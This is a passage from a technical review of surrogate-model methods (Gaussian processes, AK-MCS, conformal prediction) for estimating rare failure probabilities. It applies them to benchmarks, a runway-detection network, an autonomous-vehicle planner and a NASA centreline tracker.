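| 2 or 20 variables, one test | No | 123 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| | Yes | 237 | 102 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 2 or 20 variables, four or eight tests | No | 53 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
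| | Yes | 907 | 304 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 100 variables, one test | No | 14 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| | Yes | 86 | 19 | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| 100 variables, four or eight tests | No | 8 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Yes | 232 | 45 | 1.01 | 0.95 |

All 198 runs with an unlearned region underestimated the failure probability. Four of them reported no failures for a system that fails 3.5 times in 1,000. Overestimates in the learned regions never made up for the missing one. The combined estimate for the learned regions was typically 5% too low, and at most 6.5% too high. Yeh labels this finding exploratory because it was not among the predictions in the protocol. Yeh also added the system with 100 variables after seeing the first results.

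Of the 198 runs, 17 met the stopping rule, with estimates between 0.38 and 0.89 times the true value. The other 181 used up their budget without meeting it. Another 470 runs that had learned every region also met the rule, so about one in 29 of the runs that met it had an unlearned region. Thirteen of the 17 used methods that choose tests from a pool, as AK-MCS does. Pool methods met the rule more often in general, so this does not show that they are more likely to miss a region.

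### Why the error estimate overlooks a missed region

Yeh's rule stops the sampling when an estimate of the relative error in p stays at or below 2% for two rounds in a row:

estimated error = [sum of Φ(−U(x)) over the pool] / [number of pool points predicted to fail].

The numerator is the surrogate's own estimate of how many signs it predicts wrongly. A point in a missed failure region therefore adds very little to it if the surrogate predicts a large margin there with a small standard deviation.

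For the four-branch function with k = 6 and a pool of a million points, one of the two half-planes contains about 1,350 of the 4,450 failures. Suppose the surrogate classifies the other three regions perfectly but labels this one safe, with U = 4 at every point. Each of the 1,350 points then has a predicted 0.003% chance of being misclassified, which adds up to 0.04 expected errors. Dividing by the 3,100 predicted failures gives an estimated error of 0.001%, while the true error is 30%. Even with U = 2 throughout the missed region, the estimated error would be 1%, and the rule would still accept the result.

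The pool contains all 1,350 failing points, so a larger pool would not help. Both the prediction and the standard deviation at those points come from the fitted kernel. If the kernel extends safe results too far, as with the 10-mile length scale in the runway example, the prediction is wrong and the standard deviation is too small to indicate the error. A check has to use information from outside the surrogate. Yeh can compare the estimate for each region with its true probability on a benchmark, but a tester who does not know the regions cannot make that comparison.

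A surrogate can also miss part of a single failure region. Yeh tested the methods on a 23-bar truss with ten variables and a failure probability of 0.0015. The truss appears to have only one most probable failure point. With one test per round, the median estimate was 1.01 times the true value for AK-MCS, 0.92 for the restarted gradient search, 0.73 for the hybrid and 0.31 for an evolutionary search. The three methods with low estimates placed most of their tests close to the most probable failure point, and the surrogate wrongly classified much of the rest of the region as safe. All the runs used their full budget of about 200 evaluations without meeting the stopping rule, which would have warned the tester. Yeh added this case after seeing the main results and labels it exploratory.

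The same pattern appeared on a function of 100 variables with p = 0.0017, where failure depends on a sum of independent terms. With four tests per round, the hybrid's median estimate was 0.31 times the true value, while two pool methods were within about 1% of it. These pool methods used a plain Gaussian process with a constant mean, which did poorly in the 2021 benchmark on problems with 20 or more variables. But the function has a simple structure, and in Yeh's other 100-variable problem only two variables affect the margin. The protocol also included the 100-variable problem that was among the hardest in 2021, but Yeh did not run it.

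### What conformal prediction promises

In *AK-MCS-C²*, Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot (2026) try to remove the dependence on the kernel by replacing the Gaussian process's error bars with intervals from conformal prediction. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) describes conformal prediction as a way to give any uncertainty model a statistical guarantee.

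In the simplest version, the tester sets aside n tests that did not help fit the surrogate and records the size of the prediction error on each. The interval for a new input is the prediction plus or minus the k-th smallest of these errors, where

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

With 19 tests and α = 10%, k is 18. Suppose the 19 tests and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have occurred in any order. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It is one of the 18 smallest with probability 18/20, so the interval contains the true result with probability 90%. The argument works for any surrogate, although a bad one gets wider intervals.

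The 90% coverage is an average over many sets of 19 tests as well as over new inputs, but a tester has only one set. For about 42% of sets, the interval covers fewer than 90% of new inputs, and for 8% it covers fewer than 80%.

Few tests can be run, so Jaber and colleagues use each one for both fitting and calibration. They remove one test at a time, predict its result from the others, and divide the error by the Gaussian process's standard deviation for that prediction. A ratio of 3 means that the process was overconfident at that input. They then use the ratios to widen or narrow the error bars at new inputs. With α = 10%, the standard version of these intervals guarantees only 80% coverage (1 − 2α), and a more cautious version guarantees 90% (1 − α).

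Their method is otherwise an AK-MCS loop with a new score and a new stopping rule. Among the pool points whose interval contains zero, it tests the one with the widest interval. The lower bound on p is the fraction of pool points whose whole interval is at or below zero, and the upper bound is the fraction whose interval includes any value at or below zero. (The paper's formulas reverse the two labels.) Sampling stops when the bounds differ by at most 0.001, which is ten points in a pool of 10,000. The four-branch function with k = 7 has only about 22 failures in such a pool, so the bounds can still differ by nearly half of p when sampling stops.

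The most informative result comes from a modified Rastrigin function, which has two variables and many separate failure regions:

g(x₁, x₂) = 10 − (x₁² − 5 cos 2πx₁) − (x₂² − 5 cos 2πx₂).

One benchmark has a failure probability of 0.073. Over 50 repetitions, the median estimate with the U score was 25.7% too low after 409 runs. The standard deviation had collapsed around the explored regions, and U was above the stopping threshold in untested regions. Expected feasibility and both conformal versions came within 0.7% of the true value after 525 to 564 runs. On an oscillator with six variables, expected feasibility stopped after 32 runs with an estimate 5.5% too high, while the conformal versions took about 100 runs and came within 1.5%.

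### When the sampling rule chooses the tests

In both versions, the guarantee requires exchangeable tests. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) states that it also requires a fitting method that treats all the data symmetrically. Active sampling breaks exchangeability because it uses earlier results to choose where later tests cluster, while the inputs to be predicted come from the operating distribution. Errors near the boundary, where tests are dense, may not resemble errors in regions with no tests.

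Jaber and colleagues could measure actual coverage because they knew the true function. The table gives the median share of untested pool points whose true margin was inside the interval when sampling stopped.

| Problem | Standard version, 80% promised | Cautious version, 90% promised |
|---|---|---|
| Four-branch, k = 6 | 73.9% | 88.6% |
| Four-branch, k = 7 | 74.9% | 90.5% |
| Modified Rastrigin | 99.8% | 96.9% |
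| Oscillator, six variables | 80.0% | 90.5% |

On the four-branch function, the standard version's coverage fell below even its weaker guarantee. This does not strictly contradict the guarantee, which concerns an average while the table gives medians, but it is still a concern. On the oscillator, coverage fell gradually from about 90% as the tests moved towards the boundary, which Jaber and colleagues suspect is due to the loss of exchangeability. The cautious version held up well. They take this as evidence that the guarantee weakens gradually under active sampling. However, the evidence comes from four test functions, and measuring coverage this way on a real system would require running the expensive tests.

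The intervals can be corrected when the tester knows how the inputs were chosen. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) shows that they remain valid if each recorded error is weighted by its input's density under the new distribution divided by that input's density under the old one. Importance sampling uses the same ratio. That result covers two distributions fixed in advance. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) allows the new distribution to depend on earlier results, and *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends this to many rounds of selection.

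Prinster and colleagues prove that a valid interval exists for any joint distribution of the data that has a density. In general, computing it requires summing the probabilities of every possible order of the tests, and n tests have n! orders. The computation becomes practical if the sampling rule draws each input at random with known probabilities. In simulated protein design and active learning, their weighted intervals maintained the target coverage in cases where existing methods did not.

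AK-MCS-C² always tests the point with the widest interval instead of drawing tests at random, so under its own rule nearly every other order of the same tests has probability zero. The weighting then has almost no recorded errors to compare the new one with, and a strictly valid interval would usually be infinitely wide. Jaber and colleagues leave a weighted version to future work. A simpler remedy is to set aside some random tests from the operating distribution and compute the intervals from those alone. This restores the guarantee but uses part of the test budget.

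### From pointwise coverage to a bound on the failure probability

Even if the tests were exchangeable and the 90% coverage guarantee held exactly, we would learn very little from it about a rare failure. The four-branch function with k = 6 fails on 0.45% of inputs. A surrogate could place its intervals entirely above zero on all of those inputs and still cover the true margin on the other 99.55%. The upper bound from the pool would then be zero, even though coverage was far above 90%.

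To get a valid bound, note that if the system fails at an input, either the interval there reaches zero or below, or the interval misses the true margin. Hence

p ≤ P(interval reaches zero or below) + P(interval misses the true margin).

Jaber and colleagues' upper bound estimates only the first term. The guarantee limits the second term to α, which is 10% in the cautious version. Adding this 10% to the upper bound gives about 0.105 for the four-branch function, more than 20 times the true failure probability. The bounds in AK-MCS-C² are therefore useful for deciding when to stop, but they are not confidence bounds on p.

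Choosing a smaller α does not avoid this. In the simple version with n tests set aside, the rank k cannot exceed n, so α cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1). Limiting the second term to 1 in 10,000 takes at least 9,999 random tests, and even then the limit holds only on average over sets of tests. A 95% confidence bound at the same level takes about 30,000 clean tests, the same number that counting alone requires.

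### From formulas to image models

None of the systems in these three studies contains a neural network. Nearly all the margins are explicit formulas or responses of simple elastic structures, and each run returns an exact number. Most are smooth or have only a few creases. In Yeh's problems with 100 variables, the margin either depends on two of them or comes from a sum of independent terms. An image model's margin can be much less regular, with several conditions interacting and a small change in one of them turning a pass into a failure.

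The Rastrigin function gives some idea of how many more runs an irregular function can require. It has only two variables, like the four-branch function, and fails 16 times as often, yet the cautious conformal version needed 541 runs on it, compared with 66 on the four-branch function with k = 6. That version's estimates varied by 11% between repetitions, while 541 random tests without a surrogate would have had a relative error of about 15%, so most of the surrogate's benefit was gone. Expected feasibility did better, with a variation of 3% after 564 runs. The Rastrigin function's ripples have the same width everywhere, which suits a stationary kernel, but an image model may be less regular.

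Benchmarks are therefore more useful for ruling methods out than for approving them. A stopping rule that accepts a 62% underestimate on a formula with four known failure regions cannot by itself support a safety claim about a detector. Success on the same formula would not show that the method works on a detector, because it depends on how well the kernel suits that formula. The figure of one accepted run in 29 also cannot be applied to a detector. Yeh says the study does not show how often regions go unlearned in systems whose failure regions are unknown. For such systems, Yeh suggests checking how well the chosen tests cover the input space, or drawing independent validation tests, but tried neither. A coverage check can reveal large gaps between tests, but it needs an assumption about how small a failure region can be.

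## Simulator tests of learned systems

A flight simulator can render the camera view from any point on an approach, so a tester can run an image model under the conditions that a learning function selects. But nobody knows the true failure probability of such a model, so the tester has to judge an estimate by the method that produced it.

### Testing the runway detector

Moss and colleagues tested a prototype runway detector from Xwing, a company that was developing autonomous cargo aircraft. The detector is a convolutional neural network that finds the corners of the runway in an image, which lets the aircraft work out its position during an automatic landing. The test images came from X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator. Each test had two inputs, the glide slope angle (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles).

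The researchers set the operating distribution by hand. The angle is normally distributed with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The distance from the runway follows one half of a normal curve centered at the runway with a standard deviation of 1 mile, so only about 5% of the probability lies beyond 2 miles.

A Gaussian process predicts numbers of any size, while the detector gave only 0 for a hit and 1 for a miss. Moss and colleagues therefore converted the results with the logit, ln(y/(1 − y)), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. The logits of 0 and 1 are infinite, so they first moved the results slightly inwards, to ε and 1 − ε. A miss then becomes +c and a hit −c, where

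c = ln((1 − ε)/ε)/a,

and the constant a sets how steeply the predictions change near the boundary. They fitted the surrogate to these values and transformed each prediction back into a chance of failure f(x). The surrogate predicts a miss where f(x) is at least 50%. The kernel is the exponential one from the runway example, also called Matérn 1/2, with σ and ℓ both fixed at exp(−1/10), about 0.90. The same length scale applies to angle and distance.

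Each round t adds three tests, one from each of three learning functions:

1. Exploration picks the input with the highest s(x) π(x)^(1/(bt)).
2. Boundary refinement picks the input with the highest [f(x)(1 − f(x)) + 0.1 s(x)] π(x)^(1/(bt)). The product f(x)(1 − f(x)) peaks where f(x) is 50%.
3. Failure sampling draws an input at random from the operating distribution, restricted to inputs where f(x) + 0.1 s(x) is at least 50%.

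The exponent with the constant b weakens the influence of the operating distribution with each round. With b = 1, the score of an input with a hundredth of the peak density is multiplied by 0.01 in the first round, 0.63 in the tenth and 0.95 in the hundredth. Early tests therefore concentrate on common approaches, and later ones spread across the whole range.

After 333 rounds, the detector had missed the runway in 571 of 999 tests, with failures in several separate regions. The 57% failure rate in these tests only reflects which conditions were tested. Weighting the results by the operating distribution gives an estimated failure probability of 0.0058, which settled after just over 400 tests.

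### Where the 0.0058 comes from

None of the 999 results enters the estimate directly. The surrogate classifies every point on a 500-by-500 grid of angles and distances, and the estimate is the share of operating probability on the points it predicts to fail:

p̂ = Σ π(xᵢ) 1[f(xᵢ) ≥ 0.5] / Σ π(xᵢ).

Moss and colleagues describe this estimate as importance sampling, but it uses predicted outcomes, so even an exact calculation gives only the surrogate's failure rate. They could not have reweighted the real results instead, because exploration and boundary refinement always test the highest-scoring input, which leaves no sampling density to divide by. For systems in which the same input can pass one time and fail the next, they describe a random version of these functions with a 99% interval, but they report no interval for the runway detector.

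The values of c and σ don't affect which inputs the surrogate predicts to fail, because the predictions are proportional to c and σ cancels out of the formula for m(x). For tests along a line, the length scale has no effect either. Without noise, a surrogate with this kernel predicts that each untested input between two tests has the same outcome as the nearer test. If the detector finds the runway at 1 and 3 miles, the surrogate predicts that it will find the runway everywhere in between. With two input variables this is only approximately true, but the estimate still leaves out most of the uncertainty between tests because, like AK-MCS, it counts a pass wherever the chance of failure is below 50%.

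Suppose the detector also fails in a patch 0.1 degrees wide and 0.1 miles long, around a 3-degree slope half a mile from the runway. The operating probability of this patch is 0.0056, so even a region this small would nearly double the failure probability. The chance that 999 random tests all miss it is 0.4%. Active sampling placed many tests in this part of the input space and may well have found such a patch, but the paper does not calculate a limit on what the sampling could have missed.

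Random testing would have given a much rougher estimate but a valid bound. At p = 0.0058, 999 random tests would produce about 6 misses. The estimate would have a relative error of about 41%, and the exact binomial method would give a 95% upper bound of 1.2%.

The surrogate could also have helped bound the failure rate. The inputs it predicts will fail have a total operating probability of 0.58%, and a cautious tester can count them all as failures, then draw 1,000 new random inputs from the rest. If the detector finds the runway in all 1,000, the 95% upper bound is 0.58% + 0.30% = 0.88%. If all 1,999 tests had been random, they would have contained about 12 misses and given a bound of 0.97%. The gain is small, but the bound holds even if the surrogate is wrong. Moss and colleagues do not report such a check.

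Any such bound still depends on the hand-set operating distribution. Moss and colleagues emphasise this and recommend learning the distribution from flight data. If the detector failed exactly when the angle exceeded 4.26 degrees, p would be 0.0058 with the hand-set standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, 0.018 with 0.6 degrees, and 0.0008 with 0.4 degrees. The distribution of distances matters too. An aircraft at constant speed spends as much time between 3 and 4 miles as between 2 and 3, so if every camera frame counted equally, about half of the operating probability would lie beyond 2 miles instead of 5%.

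The estimate also does not account for everything else that changes the image, such as weather, time of day, roll angle and airport, or for the difference between X-Plane's images and a real camera's. Moss and colleagues suggest adding the missing conditions as inputs and checking a selection of the simulated approaches in flight.

### Toy problems and the ablation

To measure the method's error, Moss and colleagues applied it to three functions of two variables with known failure probabilities. The first has a rounded failure region modelled on the one they had observed for the runway detector, the second has two separate square regions, and the third has three separate smooth regions. They also used other rules to choose the 999 tests and fitted the same Gaussian process to the results. The table gives the relative error of the estimated failure probability.

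| Rule for choosing tests | Rounded region | Two squares | Three regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three learning functions | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Uniform random | 26% | 17% | 4.9% |
| Latin hypercube | 45% | 24% | 10% |
| Sobol sequence, an evenly spread design | 51% | 27% | 0.8% |
| Regular grid | 58% | 26% | 0.3% |

On the rounded region, the surrogate fitted to the Latin hypercube tests classified 99.2% of the input space correctly, but its estimate of the failure probability was still 45% off. Failures are extremely rare there under the operating distribution, and plain Monte Carlo produced no estimate after 252,500 draws. Nearly all the failure probability lies along a short stretch of boundary, where a small error in the boundary's position has a large effect on the estimate.

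These are strong results for large failure regions. Judging by how often evenly spread tests failed, the rounded region takes up about a third of the input space, and the failure regions in the other two problems take up about 5%. Any reasonable design would find regions of that size. The rounded region also copies a shape the method had already found, so it doesn't test whether the method missed something on the real detector.

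An ablation by Moss and colleagues is more informative about missed regions. To see what each of the three learning functions contributes, they ran every combination on the two squares, with 90 tests and five repetitions.

| Learning functions | Error in the failure probability | Share of tests that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4.4% | 4% |
| Boundary refinement | 94% | 41% |
| Failure sampling | 22% | 71% |
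| Exploration and boundary refinement | 18% | 19% |
| Exploration and failure sampling | 10% | 32% |
| Boundary refinement and failure sampling | 25% | 44% |
| All three | 3.6% | 30% |

With boundary refinement alone, the surrogate still classified 96% of the input space correctly. But the most likely failure it found was only a tenth as likely as the one found using all three functions, so the surrogate had probably mapped the less likely square and missed the other. The same kind of error occurred in the benchmarks, where failure regions also went unlearned.

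For estimating p on this problem, exploration alone did almost as well as all three functions together, and with five repetitions the difference could be chance. The other two functions find many more failures, which is useful to engineers who want to fix them.

### What became of the certification effort

Moss and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their work was supplementing the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. It was to be used alongside DO-178C, the established standard for aircraft software. Xwing funded the study and employed two of its four authors.

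In 2023, Xwing became the first company to formally begin certification of a large uncrewed aircraft, a converted Cessna Caravan, according to AIN's *Joby Aviation Acquires Autonomous Flight Pioneer Xwing* (2024). Aerospace Testing International reports that the aircraft's control system uses machine learning to detect runways. Joby Aviation, which develops electric air taxis, bought the technology in 2024.

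In September 2026 Joby's autonomous Caravan made a 3,199-mile trip across the United States, taxiing, taking off and landing by itself. Ryan (2026), in *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast*, reports that a safety pilot was on board but made no control inputs, and that staff supervised the aircraft remotely. His article does not mention certification. Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* presents the flights as a source of data for "future FAA airspace integration", which suggests that approval is still some way off. Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End* describes certification flight tests, but these are for Joby's air taxi.

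The FAA does not appear to have certified the autonomous Caravan, and it is unclear whether Xwing submitted the 0.0058 estimate or how the FAA assessed it. The certification effort therefore shows that a company found the method useful, but not that a regulator accepted a surrogate's estimate.

### GUARD and its 70% threshold

If every combination of input values is tested, 1,000 tests are enough for about 32 values of each input when there are two inputs, but only 4 when there are five. Tu, Suo and colleagues (2023) used five inputs in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They used GUARD, their method from the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto, to test a motion planner (the software that decides how a vehicle moves), not a perception model.

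The planner drove through ten simulated scenarios, such as a car cutting in or traffic merging from a ramp, each with five adjustable parameters. It failed a test if it came within 1 metre of a collision, so the test returned a graded margin. The Gaussian process had a separate length scale for each parameter, and GUARD refitted the kernel every 50 tests. GUARD ran the first 200 tests where the standard deviation was largest. It chose the other 800 using the straddle score with a weight of 0.5 on the standard deviation instead of 1.96, which favours the predicted boundary over unexplored areas.

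GUARD then labels each point in the parameter space as a pass if the surrogate gives it at least a 70% chance of passing, as a failure if the chance of failing is at least 70%, and as unknown otherwise. A 70% chance corresponds to a predicted margin 0.52 standard deviations from the threshold, whereas AK-MCS requires 2.

| Measure, averaged over ten scenarios | GUARD | Best of five other methods |
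|---|---|---|
| Share of the parameter space labelled pass or fail | 94.3% | 92.4% |
| Share of all failures labelled as failures | 58.9% | 25.0% |
| Share of predicted passes that were failures | 5.9% | 16.0% |

GUARD clearly outperformed the other methods, most of which divide the parameter space into bins and have too few tests to fill them, but it still failed to identify 41% of the failures. Judging by the paper's accuracy figures, it labelled roughly a quarter of all failures "pass", and about a sixth were in the unknown part of the space.

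The 70% threshold applies to each input separately and assumes that the fitted Gaussian process is right. Up to 30% of the predicted passes could fail without contradicting it. The measured figure of 5.9% is lower because most predicted passes have a much better than 70% chance of passing. The threshold does not mean that GUARD finds 70% of the failures. It also does not bound the failure rate on the road, because GUARD has no operating distribution and all these percentages are shares of the parameter space. A tester can raise the threshold to get fewer false passes, but this makes the unknown part larger.

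The reference values come from an approximation that can also miss failures. Tu and colleagues ran the simulator on a fine grid of parameter values and interpolated linearly between the results, so that they could repeat the experiments with less computation. This leaves out any failure region that fits between the grid points, so the experiments could not penalize a method for missing one.

The results also depended heavily on the kernel. GUARD multiplies the kernels of the five parameters. When Tu and colleagues added them instead, the share of failures found fell to 24%, and 21% of the predicted passes were failures. When they neither rescaled the parameters nor fitted the kernel, GUARD could label only 0.04% of the parameter space. Moss and colleagues used a fixed kernel with a single length scale, which may have been adequate for two inputs but would be much riskier with five.

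GUARD is more convincing when it compares two versions of the same software. It labelled 24.0% of the parameter space as failures for a more aggressive variant of the planner, compared with 18.5% for the original. It also produced tests that the original passed and the variant failed, including a lane change that ended in a collision with merging traffic. An engineer can rerun such a test and confirm the failure without relying on the surrogate.

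### NASA's centreline tracker

A system that steers an aircraft along the runway on the ground is more similar to the runway detector. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it points, and a simple controller then steers. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) analyses this system with a surrogate, using only data from the X-Plane flight simulator. The network's training images also came from X-Plane, according to *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, an earlier NASA and Boeing paper by He, Yu and colleagues.

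Each run simulates the trip down the runway in real time and takes about 3 minutes. At that rate, 1,000 runs take 50 hours, and the 30,000 runs without a failure needed for an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 take two months, unless several simulators run in parallel. A surrogate is therefore more useful here than for a detector that needs only one image per test. Each run also records the largest distance from the centreline, which provides a graded margin. The limit was 40 feet in several of the experiments.

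Unlike the surrogates described so far, this one splits the input space into parts and fits a simple model in each, so it avoids a stationary kernel's assumption that the function is equally smooth everywhere. It represents its uncertainty with many alternative splits.

The tracker's performance changed abruptly with the time of day. Its network was trained only on images taken at 9 a.m. It did well through the late morning but stopped working in the afternoon, when the aircraft's own shadow fell on the runway. He and Schumann place the drop after 2 p.m. and derive a rule that the system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. The earlier paper places the drop after 1 p.m., so its time is uncertain by about an hour, and the rule may allow the system to operate after its performance has dropped.

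Time of day was not an input to the runway detector. If the NASA team had fixed the clock at 9 a.m. and varied only the starting position and heading, a surrogate could have mapped the effect of those two inputs perfectly without showing how the detector performed in the afternoon.

He and colleagues also simulated faulty cameras. The aircraft usually veered left off the runway when the brightness or contrast was set badly. One run failed because the simulated engine ran out of fuel, but a pass-or-fail label would have made the image settings look like the cause.

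In another experiment they covered part of the image with a black square 10 pixels wide to represent dirt on the lens. The square made little difference in most positions but caused large errors near the horizon or the front wheel. He and Schumann found that a second network was worse overall but less sensitive to dirt, and they designed a monitor that switches to it when dirt appears in a critical position.

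Both papers use the surrogate to find operating limits, not to estimate a failure probability. Estimating one would require an operating distribution for dirt, brightness and departure times, which was not available. The limits are convincing because an engineer can check the failures caused by the shadow and the dirt positions in the images.

### Newer studies with more inputs

Simulator studies from 2025 and 2026 vary more conditions, but they don't use a Gaussian process to estimate a perception model's failure probability. The closest, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), tests five object detectors on a stop sign under several weather settings and with three objects that hide the sign to different degrees. It identifies the conditions that affect detection most. A tester could use this ranking to decide which inputs a surrogate needs.

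For runway detection, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes the aircraft's position and orientation on a normal approach with six parameters, whereas Moss and colleagues used two. The description is still limited to clear daylight and a fully visible runway. Images of the same runway were so similar that the researchers kept each runway's images together when splitting the data into training and validation sets. By the same reasoning, a thousand simulated approaches to one runway provide little information about another runway.

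Some studies don't use images. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds an error to the nearest vehicle's position as perceived by a commercial truck's software. The error can change at every time step, so a single test has many inputs. These tests show how the truck responds to perception errors, but the probability of those errors has to come from another source, such as tests of the detector.

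With so many inputs, researchers mostly use methods other than Gaussian processes. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) adapts the sampling distribution to the system's current state at every step. Its estimates were more accurate than those of existing sampling methods on four systems. These methods need far more tests than Gaussian processes do. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a generative network to propose failures, with a limit of 50,000 to 100,000 simulations per problem. Computing a reference value to check the estimates against can take many more simulations. For a simulated lander with a failure probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, it took 2 billion random simulations and 520 days of computing time.

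*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) turns tests of an image model into an interval for the safety of the whole vehicle. The paper's model has only one input, the distance to a parked car. The researchers used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to test an automatic emergency brake that relies on the YOLOv11 detector. They collected 181,000 detection results from 500 approaches at constant speed and sorted them into bins by distance. They put a confidence interval on the detection probability in each bin, then calculated an interval for the probability that the car would brake in time. Separate runs with the brake active gave a reference value for this probability. For every bin width they tried, the calculated interval contained the reference value's whole confidence interval. When the model used the estimated detection probabilities without confidence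 intervals, its result never contained the true value.

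## Fitting the surrogate to an image model's test results

A simulator can render any view that the learning function selects. A tester who works with recorded images has a fixed pool and a budget to label only a small part of it. The tester can choose which images to label but cannot test a condition that nobody recorded. It is also less clear what the surrogate's inputs should be. In a simulator, they are the settings that produced the image, but a recorded image comes with only its pixels and perhaps a few notes on the conditions.

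### Pixels, conditions or embeddings

The pixels contain everything the model sees, but there are far too many of them to use as inputs to the surrogate. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, and a Gaussian process treats two images as similar if the distance between their values is small. Moving the camera slightly in front of a fence changes thousands of these values without changing the scene, while adding a distant pedestrian changes a few dozen and can turn a pass into a failure. A few hundred labelled images are not enough to learn which differences affect the test result.

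The surrogate can take as inputs a few recorded conditions, such as distance, light and weather, that an engineer can interpret. Moss and colleagues used two such conditions for the runway detector. *Predicting the Reliability of an Image Classifier under Image Distortion* (Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses the level of distortion applied to the images to predict whether a classifier's accuracy at that level stays above a chosen threshold. But a short list of inputs leaves out everything else that varies from one image to the next.

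The surrogate can also compare images by their embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers, often a few hundred or a few thousand, that a neural network computes from an image on the way to its answer. Similar scenes usually have similar embeddings, but the distance between embeddings depends on what the network learned to tell apart, so images close together may not be equally likely to make the detector fail. If the embedding comes from the detector under test, an image with a missed pedestrian may land among images of empty roads because the detector missed the pedestrian. The labelled images nearby are then all passes, so the surrogate predicts a pass for this image too. An embedding from another network avoids this problem but may not reflect the glare or blur that causes the detector to fail. The tester can also train an embedding on the test results, but that requires enough failures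 to learn from.

Whatever the inputs, the tester can average the predicted chance of failure over a large random sample of unlabelled images from operation, and so doesn't need a formula for the operating distribution.

### When the inputs leave something out

Two photographs taken from 2 miles in clear air can differ in cloud shadow, worn paint or dirt on the lens, and the detector may find the runway in one and miss it in the other. There is then no limit-state function of distance and visibility alone. Let x stand for the recorded conditions and Z for everything else. What the surrogate has to learn is a failure rate at each input,

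r(x) = P(g(x, Z) ≤ 0, given x), with p = ∫ r(x) π(x) dx.

A Gaussian process without noise cannot represent a detector that sometimes passes and sometimes fails at the same input. Its standard deviation is zero at a tested input, so after one pass at 2 miles it gives a failure there zero probability. If the data contain both a pass and a failure at exactly the same input, the equations for fitting it have no solution.

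Repeated tests at one input would measure r(x) directly, but slowly. Twenty passes out of twenty give a 95% upper bound of 14% at that input, and a bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 passes. With recorded images, each repeat also has to be another photograph with the same recorded conditions. The surrogate therefore has to pool results from neighbouring inputs, and it needs a noise model to do so. The usual one adds a noise variance σ_n² to the diagonal of the kernel table K. The predicted chance of failure then becomes

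Φ(−m(x)/√(s²(x) + σ_n²)),

which allows for uncertainty about the average margin at x and for variation around it.

The source of the noise determines whether to keep the second term. *Reliability analysis for data-driven noisy models using active learning* (Pires, Moustapha and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the failure probability of the noise-free system from the larger one that random testing of the noisy system converges to. Suppose the margin has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 across the recorded conditions, and that the margin and the noise are both normally distributed. The noise-free failure probability is Φ(−3) = 0.00135. With noise, the failure probability rises to Φ(−3/√1.25) = 0.0036 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and to 0.017 if it has a standard deviation of 1.

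Pires and colleagues use the Gaussian process to filter out noise and recover the noise-free value. This is right when the scatter comes from a measuring instrument or a numerical solver. But cloud shadow and worn paint occur in operation, and the failures they cause are real. Filtering out their effects in the last example would understate the failure probability by a factor of nearly 13. Labelling errors are true noise, but in the test results they look the same as this hidden variation. Having a second person relabel some of the images can help separate the two.

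Pires and colleagues also assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere. For pass-or-fail results, the variance is r(x)(1 − r(x)), which is 0.25 where half the tests fail and about 0.001 where one in a thousand fails. Hidden variation in a graded margin also changes with the test conditions, since dirt on the lens matters most when the camera faces the sun.

### Two passes and two length scales

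The runway example showed how strongly a prediction depends on the length scale. The effect is even larger for the squared-exponential kernel, a common choice that assumes very smooth functions:

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)).

Suppose the tester has measured a margin of 0.3, without noise, at both x = −0.25 and x = 0.25, and wants to predict the margin at x = 0.

| | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
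| Kernel value between the two tests | 0.88 | 0.000004 |
| Kernel value between a test and x = 0 | 0.97 | 0.044 |
| Predicted margin at x = 0 | 0.309 | 0.026 |
| Standard deviation at x = 0 | 0.044 | 0.998 |
| Predicted chance of failure | about 1 in 10¹² | 49% |

Neither figure is much evidence about the detector. With the short length scale, x = 0 is 2.5 length scales from the nearest test, so the prediction is close to the prior, which has mean zero and therefore a 50% chance of failure. With the long length scale, the kernel makes it very unlikely that the function dips below zero between the tests. The result also depends on assuming no hidden variation. If hidden variation gives the margins a standard deviation of just 0.1, the chance of failure with ℓ = 1 rises from 1 in 10¹² to about 1%.

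The two results are 2.2 times as probable under ℓ = 1 as under ℓ = 0.1, which is very weak evidence. Two further margins of 0.3, at x = −0.75 and x = 0.75, increase the ratio to 37. Even a large ratio would not settle the matter, because it compares only functions whose smoothness is the same everywhere. Tests spaced half a unit apart can rule out a function that is rough everywhere, but not one that is rough only between the tests. For example, a detector with a margin of 0.3 everywhere except in a narrow dip around zero would return the same four results.

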